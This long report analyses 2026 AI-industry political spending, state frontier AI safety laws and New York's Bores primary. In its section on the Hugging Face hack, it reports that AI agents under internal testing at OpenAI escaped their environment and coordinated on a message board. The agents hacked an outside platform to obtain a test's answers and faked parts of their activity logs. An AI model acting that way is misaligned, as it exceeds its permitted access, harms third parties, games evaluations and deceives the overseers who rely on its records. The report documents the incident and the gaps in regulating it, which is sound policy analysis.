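Public First is organised around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that raises most of the money and passes some of it to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, spends mainly on Democrats. Defending Our Values PAC, led by the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, spends on Republicans. The third, also called Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes money to the other two.

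Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by 30 September 2026, including $15.4 million from the nonprofit Public First Action. Defending Our Values had raised $8.4 million, including $7.9 million from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The Public First super PAC had raised $4.9 million, only $1 million of it from the nonprofit. Excluding Public First's transfers to the two party arms, the three committees had raised about $29.7 million, of which roughly $24.3 million, or 82 percent, came through Public First Action. By 1 December the party arms had reported $26.4 million in independent expenditures, including $15 million supporting Alex Bores.

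Most of the named donors work at AI companies, particularly Anthropic. Transformer lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and just under $1 million from Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave $400,000 to Public First and $100,000 to each party arm. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. Citation Needed's *Public First* dates Amodei's gift to 4 May 2026 and most of the other large gifts to June, shortly before Bores's New York primary.

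Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first gift, it argued that there were no official guardrails for AI and "no federal framework on the horizon". A spokesperson later told Transformer that the company had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*), although many people had expected it to pay for campaign advertising. The July announcement (Anthropic, 2026) described a wider restriction, under which neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

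If Public First Action has respected these conditions, none of the $24.3 million it gave to its super PACs came from Anthropic, and the people who did provide it are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this argument in spring 2026, when the amount was at least $5.5 million. According to White's tracker, Anthropic is the network's main funder. This is true if only publicly named donors are counted, but it can't be true of the election spending unless the nonprofit broke the conditions or Anthropic's staff gave far more than the filings show.

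The restriction also limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it may seem to. A large gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns, if Public First Action would otherwise have spent that money on education. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened, because the nonprofit doesn't publish a budget that separates education from campaign work.

By the end of June, Public First Action said that it had raised $80 million. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its initial $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so about $60 million had come from others. Anthropic's second gift would have brought the total to around $100 million. Less than a third of that had reached the network's own super PACs by September. The rest could pay for issue advertising and policy work, or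 go to other groups. For example, the nonprofit gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that opposed a candidate for a House seat in California.

In federal races, Leading the Future's donors are better known than Public First's. That is awkward for Public First, which wants AI companies to be more open. Donors who work at rival AI companies might reasonably want to keep their gifts secret from their employers, but that doesn't help voters who want to know who paid for an advertisement. Leading the Future may still have more undisclosed money overall. Its unexplained $64 million is more than twice what Public First Action had sent to its super PACs, though some of the $64 million may only have been pledged.

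### Meta's committees and state offices

Meta has stayed outside both networks. It has put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into META California, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which listed both committees as dormant on 22 June 2026. Meta's two active committees, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, were much smaller. Meta gave $1.37 million in February to Forge the Future Project, which works in Texas state races. Making Our Tomorrow paid for mailers and digital advertising in four Illinois races. The tracker put Meta's total spending at $1.9 million, less than 3 percent of the money in the two dormant committees.

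Duong also found that Meta-backed committees had mostly been active in state legislative races. A company with Meta's aims has good reasons to concentrate there. State legislatures have passed the AI laws that technology companies most want to weaken, and Congress has passed no comparable frontier rule that new members could repeal. State seats are also cheap to contest. In March, Making Our Tomorrow reported spending in batches of $47,000 to $66,000, each spread over its four races, whereas Think Big reported spending more than $2 million against Bores in a single June filing.

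Meta is known to be the donor, but its spending is harder to track. Forge the Future reports to the Texas Ethics Commission and Making Our Tomorrow to the Illinois State Board of Elections, so a tally based only on FEC records misses them. Some state reports also arrive in bulk after the money has been spent. The filings don't show which policies Meta was trying to influence, so its committees are weaker evidence of a campaign against frontier safety laws than Leading the Future's are.

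### What the networks say they want

The two large networks disagree less about preemption than their advertising suggests. Both told CNBC that they support some guardrails. Both also want to protect children online and would let federal law displace state AI laws under some conditions. Carson said that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive approach.

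His condition is the main point of disagreement. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists Public First Action's priorities, which include opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress adopts a strong federal standard. The group also wants more public visibility into AI companies, export controls on AI chips and regulation of the most serious risks.

Leading the Future's priority is uniform AI rules across the country. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios in April that they supported candidates committed to a national framework that creates jobs and protects "the safety of users, families, and communities". That description would fit a federal law that requires audits or one that places almost no duties on frontier developers. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their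 AI laws.

Common Dreams reported that Build American AI had spoken against state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a framework that the White House released in March 2026. But the network's support for the final RAISE Act suggests that it can accept modest disclosure rules if they are the same in every state. Leading the Future wants a federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be, and it seems to care more about having a limit than about where it is set. Public First appears willing to accept a limit too, but only a high one.

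Leading the Future would probably support a federal bill that copied the duties in California's SB 53 and barred states from going further. Public First would have to decide whether disclosure alone counts as a strong standard, which it doesn't address in its published priorities.

Axios reported that a third group, the nonprofit Innovation Council Action, had the backing of the White House adviser David Sacks and planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. It would use the scores to choose whom to help or oppose.

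The candidates the networks support reveal little about how the networks differ. Both backed Kevin Hern, a strong favourite in Oklahoma's Republican primary for the Senate. Defending Our Values spent $808,000 on him, and American Mission had spent $221,000 by early June. Hern may have held views on AI that suited both groups, but both also clearly stood to benefit from the goodwill of a likely senator.

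## What became of the state frontier bills that followed SB 1047?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier safety law since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. All three require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None includes SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Only Illinois requires outside audits, which begin in 2028. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and the other two take effect a year later, so only California's law has been enforceable so far.

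### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

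The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Any company that trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,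 or evading human control.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

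SB 53 doesn't set a standard that a framework has to meet. A company can promise very little, and it can later weaken its promises if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. But a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, as does one that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law therefore goes slightly further than requiring disclosure. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it as putting the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

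Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that cap is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for its narrow coverage, yet he signed SB 53, which reserves most duties for companies with high revenue. This suggests that he objected less to the narrow coverage than to what SB 1047 would have required of the covered companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

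### What opponents had removed from SB 53

Wiener had already dropped much of SB 1047's approach by July 2025. He ended one message announcing that month's amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have needed that ability. The bill still required independent audits, starting in 2030.

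Legislators removed the audits in the amendments of 5 September. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covered, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) also attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

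The committee's list is unusually direct evidence of industry influence, although it doesn't match each cut to the group that wanted it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Chamber of Progress argued that detailed safety reports could expose trade secrets and help malicious actors. It also objected to a $100 million compute-cost test that was not in the amended bill, so parts of its letter were probably about an earlier draft.

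Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI did not. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) proposed that California build the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into any route to compliance. The final law makes a much smaller concession of this kind, allowing the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. The committee did not list this provision among the changes made for opponents, so OpenAI's letter may not be the reason for it.

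Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that Leading the Future and Meta's California super PAC both launched before the September amendments. Legislators may have had this in mind, but the committee's analysis discusses only groups' positions on the bill.

The amended bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The Assembly margin was much wider than SB 1047's. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that two trade associations, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, still asked Newsom for a veto despite the amendments. The companies responded more mildly, with Meta calling the law "a positive step" and Collin McCune of a16z saying it included some thoughtful provisions for start-ups.

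### New York's RAISE Act, from passage to final text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through California's. The RAISE Act, Assemblyman Alex Bores's bill, was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill had thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts as under SB 1047 for a model at that bill's cost threshold.

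Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign bills on this condition, and the legislature then passes "chapter amendments" to the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and she signed them on 27 March. The statute contained the old thresholds until then, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains, but no developer had to comply with them because the law was not yet in effect.

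Most of the amendments copied California's law. They replaced the compute-cost test with the $500 million revenue test, and much of Bores's text with California's provisions on frameworks and transparency reports. The amendments also removed the ban on risky releases.

However, the final law is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in the June bill. Large developers must also keep the state informed about their ownership, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The Department of Financial Services gets a new AI oversight office and the power to write rules, so New York can adjust some requirements without passing another law. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. But the forum finds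 specific protections for whistleblowers in the California and Illinois laws and none in New York's.

The changes that industry wanted are hard to separate from those that Hochul made to match California, because industry also wanted the two states' laws to match, as the praise from OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggests. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text followed a clash between pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

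The revenue test shows how the two motives overlap. New York adopted it to align with California, where legislators had raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million, the same as California's, which had also been cut from a higher figure. By copying SB 53, Hochul adopted concessions that the industry had already won in California, whether or not anyone asked for them again in New York. Alignment doesn't explain the cut from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations, since SB 53 has no separate maximum for those. The $3 million maximum looks like a compromise between Bores's bill and California's law.

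### Audits return in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Its main provisions require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours and file ownership information with the state. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

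Illinois went further than the other states by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits are not due until after 1 January 2028, and according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the framework requirement takes effect in the same later phase.

The audits make the Illinois act a strong binding rule in the sense used here, but its auditors will check less than SB 1047's would have. They will mostly compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, while SB 1047's auditors would also have examined whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent mass casualties. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that Illinois has no system for licensing or overseeing the auditors, so a lot depends on which auditors the developers choose.

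OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had argued in 2024 that frontier regulation belonged in Washington. Its strategy of "reverse federalism" may explain the change. If states pass compatible laws, a company gets something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) already describes their laws as "essentially a national framework".

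Early versions of Virginia's SB 384, considered in 2026, would have licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers, but the enacted version only requires a legislative commission to study the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

### The three laws compared with SB 1047

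| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (final) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
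| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm; ban on unreasonably risky releases | No new liability for harm; penalties for breaking reporting rules or the company's own framework | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

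Most of the provisions that disappeared would have constrained what a developer could build or release. SB 1047's requirement that operators of computing clusters identify their largest customers is also gone. The requirements for a written safety plan and incident reporting survived, as did California's plan for a public computing cluster. California's whistleblower protections also survived, but they now cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

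Penalties fell by more than the table suggests, because SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $1 billion, a first violation could have brought a $100 million penalty, 100 times SB 53's maximum. But California can now fine a large developer for failing to publish a framework even if nobody has been hurt or endangered, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

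### The Hugging Face hack and enforcement so far

The first major test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally used a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

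SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording leaves some doubt about this, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the developer would be the first to judge whether that deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

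Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right that the bill would have required a report, because it defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of safety controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the hack. SB 53's definition is narrow partly because of the September amendments, but the earlier wording might also have missed the hack.

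California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He cited laws on consumer protection, data security, privacy, antitrust and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, made when the company restructured, that includes security commitments. States with no frontier law have acted too. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) reports that Iowa led 15 states in demanding information from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. General state law has so far produced more visible enforcement than SB 53, under which no penalty appears to have been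 announced.

Limited information and staff may explain part of this. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Before the bill passed, the state Department of Justice told legislators that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, which its existing budget could not cover. Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), but his office's main AI case at the time concerned sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027.

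On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, objected that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but said the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The present law's $500 million revenue test could exempt most small companies if legislators applied it to the new duties. In November, Ziosi still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed to make.

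### Did industry weaken the laws, or did the veto produce a better design?

The September 2025 amendments are the best evidence that industry pressure turned SB 53 into little more than a disclosure law. Newsom's experts had recommended third-party assessments, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in July that the bill's audit requirement was meant to implement that advice. Legislators then removed the requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this left no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions.

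SB 1047's release ban and shutdown duty disappeared for a different reason. Wiener had abandoned both before the September amendments and before Leading the Future launched, to write a bill that Newsom would sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published after SB 53 passed, argued that the new bill had better prospects because it required only transparency and followed the advice of the governor's own experts. Some people also prefer this design on its merits. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that it lets governments build rules around demonstrated risks and leaves companies room to experiment.

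But the same newsletter attributes the veto partly to industry lobbying and partly to pressure from national Democratic leaders. To become law in 2025, a bill therefore had to get past a governor whom the industry had already lobbied successfully. This makes the second reading less flattering to the veto but doesn't refute it, because a modest law did spread to two more states in less than a year.

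Illinois is the strongest support for that reading. Its legislators started from the California and New York laws and added the audits that California had removed, and no House member voted no. The vote came before the Hugging Face hack became public, so the hack can't explain it. The support of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that by 2026 at least two leading developers found such audits acceptable, perhaps because the companies still write the frameworks that auditors will check.

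The design has caused delays. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026. Illinois will require them from January 2028, exactly two years later, unless a federal law displaces the Illinois requirement first. The delay for the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is still open-ended, since no state has enacted one.

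## What happened to the state legislators whom the industry opposed?

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, is the only sponsor of a state frontier AI law whom Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress on 23 June 2026 by four percentage points to a co-sponsor of the same act. The network reported no comparable spending against Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who campaigned against AI money, won his primary. There is little evidence that these races frightened other legislators, partly because legislators who quietly drop a bill leave little record of it.

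### An assemblyman in a crowded primary

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. The district runs from 14th Street in Manhattan to the top of Central Park and is so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the seat, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Bores, a former computer engineer, had worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company.

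The Leading the Future network named the RAISE Act's author as its first target in November, before Governor Hochul had signed the bill and while its terms could still change. The timing alone doesn't show that the threat influenced her.

Bores was not the obvious favourite. White notes in *Issue 106* that some of his rivals were better known: Micah Lasher, an assemblyman and former Nadler aide; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a prominent critic of President Trump. She adds that each AI network blamed the other for starting the fight. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future claimed he knew "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the groups they fund would spend millions on Bores. Public First described itself as a counterforce to people trying to buy their way out of sensible rules.

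The dates of the advertising favour Public First's version. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $326,003 against Bores on 23 January 2026 and about $1 million in total by 6 February, according to Transformer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race with $450,000 about two weeks later. But by February a separate super PAC, Dream NYC, registered with a Washington address, was also supporting Bores, according to City & State (2026).

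### Attack advertisements about immigration

One early advertisement did concern AI policy. It argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", the same argument opponents had made against SB 1047.

The second advertisement was about immigration. According to a City & State report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal agency that carries out deportations. His campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the statements false and defamatory. City & State had already reported in January that his work at Palantir complicated his stance against ICE.

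Bores says he left Palantir during Trump's first term because of its immigration work, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The article also reports that Leading the Future's donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and several major Trump donors. Democratic voters were therefore seeing advertisements that attacked Palantir's immigration contracts but came from a network partly funded by a Palantir co-founder. The advertisements had to name their sponsor, but the name "Think Big" gave viewers no hint of who its donors were.

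The network had reason to change the subject, since few Manhattan Democrats were likely to reject a candidate for wanting safety reports from AI companies, but many might reject one who had helped with deportations. Fairshake had used the same method in Ohio, and White found that AI super PACs also seldom mention AI in their ads.

### How Bores used the attacks

Bores made the spending a theme of his campaign. A week before the vote, he published *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores 2026) in The Nation, presenting the race as a test of whether politicians could restrain AI at all. The title somewhat overstated the $8.2 million that Think Big had reported to the FEC by the end. The Verge's *AI tried to bury this politician* concluded that the two AI camps had turned an obscure assemblyman into the best-known advocate of AI safety rules.

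By 3 June, Bores's campaign had raised $3.65 million, about $1 million more than Lasher's. City & State found in February that Bores drew heavily on donors outside the district, while Lasher had the highest share of local money among the four main candidates.

Some of that outside money came from employees of AI companies. Transformer counts $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was a main funder of the attacks. With smaller sums from Microsoft and Meta staff, these gifts made up roughly a tenth of what the candidate had raised by June. The attacks may have prompted some of them, but donors who work on AI had reason to support the author of the RAISE Act anyway.

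Supporters used the threat as an argument for donating. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Leading the Future wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician so that all the others would take note. It also accused the network of running dishonest advertisements and paying influencers without disclosure. The appeal is partisan and weak evidence for those accusations, but it shows that the threat also helped the network's opponents organise.

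### The spending, month by month

Think Big spent steadily from January to May and then doubled its total in June. Jobs and Democracy started later and spent most of its money in the last three weeks. The first row below comes from Bloomberg Government, the last from the counts compared in the next part, and the rest from the running totals in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
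|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| End of March | $2.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Early May | $2.6 million | About $1.9 million |
| 1 June | $4.1 million | $3.0 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 19 June | $8.15 million | $8.3 million |
| Final | $8.2 million | $13 million to $15 million |

Through the end of March, Think Big outspent its rival, Jobs and Democracy, almost five to one. A single filing in early June listed another $2.1 million in spending against Bores, mostly for television. Jobs and Democracy overtook Think Big in spending only four days before the vote.

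You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, also supported Bores and had spent $1.9 million on him by early June. Dream NYC had added about $582,000. Across all these groups, Transformer had already counted $5.5 million in support at that point, against $4.2 million in opposition. Outside groups opposing Bores outspent those supporting him during the winter, but not in the final weeks.

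### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the race range from $19 million to more than $29 million, mostly because they include different groups and end on different dates.

| Source | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | $18.9 million | The two networks, for and against, to 22 June |
| White, *Issue 106* | $19 million | The two networks and Larsen's committee, shortly before the vote |
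| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two networks, for and against, from FEC records in October |
| Stan | About $23 million | More than $8.1 million against and about $15 million from Public First |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | $8 million against and $19 million from all groups that favour AI safeguards |
| WYSU | More than $29 million | AI and technology groups, for and against |

Citation Needed puts spending on the attack at $8.2 million, all of it through Think Big. This is the most certain of the figures, since every other count is close to it.

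The supporting side's spending is less certain. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for both networks together, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First after subtracting the other network's $8.2 million. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives about $15 million for Public First. The two figures differ by about $1.9 million, even though both cover the same network and date from months after the vote.

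Repeated entries in the filings could explain the gap. White's itemised list of June spending shows Jobs and Democracy buying digital advertising for $294,142 six times, four of them on the same day. It also shows five digital purchases of $114,285 on 16 June, and several identical purchases of television and newspaper space. Counting identical purchases of the same type on the same day only once would remove about $2.1 million, slightly more than the gap. If the committee reported some purchases twice, for example by amending an earlier filing, Sledge's lower total is probably right. But a committee can also buy equal amounts of space from several outlets, in which case the $15 million total would be right. The safest estimate is that the two networks spent between $21 million and $23 million.

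Other groups account for most of the remaining difference. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million in support. Public First's $15 million, Larsen's $2 million, Dream NYC's early spending and $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance come to nearly $18 million, and later spending by Dream NYC could account for the rest. The $29 million in WYSU (2026) covers a broader category of AI and technology groups.

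### Did the money defeat Bores?

Lasher won with 41,940 votes, or 38.9 percent. Bores had 37,637, or 34.9 percent, and Schlossberg finished third with 10.9 percent. The margin was 4,303 votes out of nearly 108,000, so Bores would have won if about 2,200 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. In a race that close, $8.2 million of negative advertising could easily have made the difference, but so could many other things.

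City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) calls Lasher Nadler's chosen successor, and Governor Hochul, his former boss, stood beside him at the victory party. Most of the Democratic establishment backed Lasher, while Bores had strong union support, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher. Together with Think Big's attacks, that brought outside spending against Bores to about $18 million, roughly what the groups supporting Bores spent.

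The polls give some support to the view that the attacks helped Bores at first. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). A Schoen Cooperman poll in early February, shortly after the advertising began, put Bores at 9 percent. By mid-May, four pollsters had him between 20 and 26 percent.

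Much of this rise may come from comparing different pollsters. Three polls taken around the end of February put Bores at 11, 11 and 20 percent, a spread too wide to be a change in opinion. Hart Research's two polls put him at 19 percent in March and 21 percent in May, while Lasher rose from 14 to 20 percent with no AI network supporting him. Several candidates' supporters were still making up their minds, and the two assemblymen gained as Schlossberg lost support.

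The last weeks of the race are more informative. An Emerson College poll on 16 and 17 May had Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20, with 32 percent undecided. Think Big spent about 60 percent of its money after that poll, and Jobs and Democracy spent more than 80 percent. Yet Lasher's lead grew only from two points in the poll to four in the June result, a change well within the poll's margin of error of 4.8 points. The two ad campaigns may have cancelled each other out, or neither may have moved many voters. The poll can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how Bores would have done if only one side had advertised.

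The results by neighbourhood don't settle it either. Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, which he represents in the Assembly. He also took many Upper East Side precincts that Bores, an East Side assemblyman, had been likely to win. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown. Television attacks might have hurt Bores among older voters near his home base, but so might Bloomberg's money or the endorsements of familiar Democrats. Think Big's filings show what kinds of advertising it bought but don't show which neighbourhoods saw it.

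The money supporting Bores also gave Lasher a way to attack him. In a June debate, Lasher said that Bores was telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while Anthropic and a crypto billionaire paid to elect him (Fortune (2026)). Lasher put Anthropic's part at $1 million. Jobs and Democracy had by then spent about $3.5 million, though Anthropic had barred the use of its own gifts in elections. Voters who disliked AI money could see this as a reason to distrust Bores, and Lasher could campaign against both networks at once.

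Leading the Future probably contributed less to the defeat than its spending suggests. Rogelberg writes that observers expected Lasher to win, and Calvin noticed that the network did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". This restraint is weak evidence, since the network also had good reason not to boast about defeating a popular cause. But City & State overstated the result when it listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

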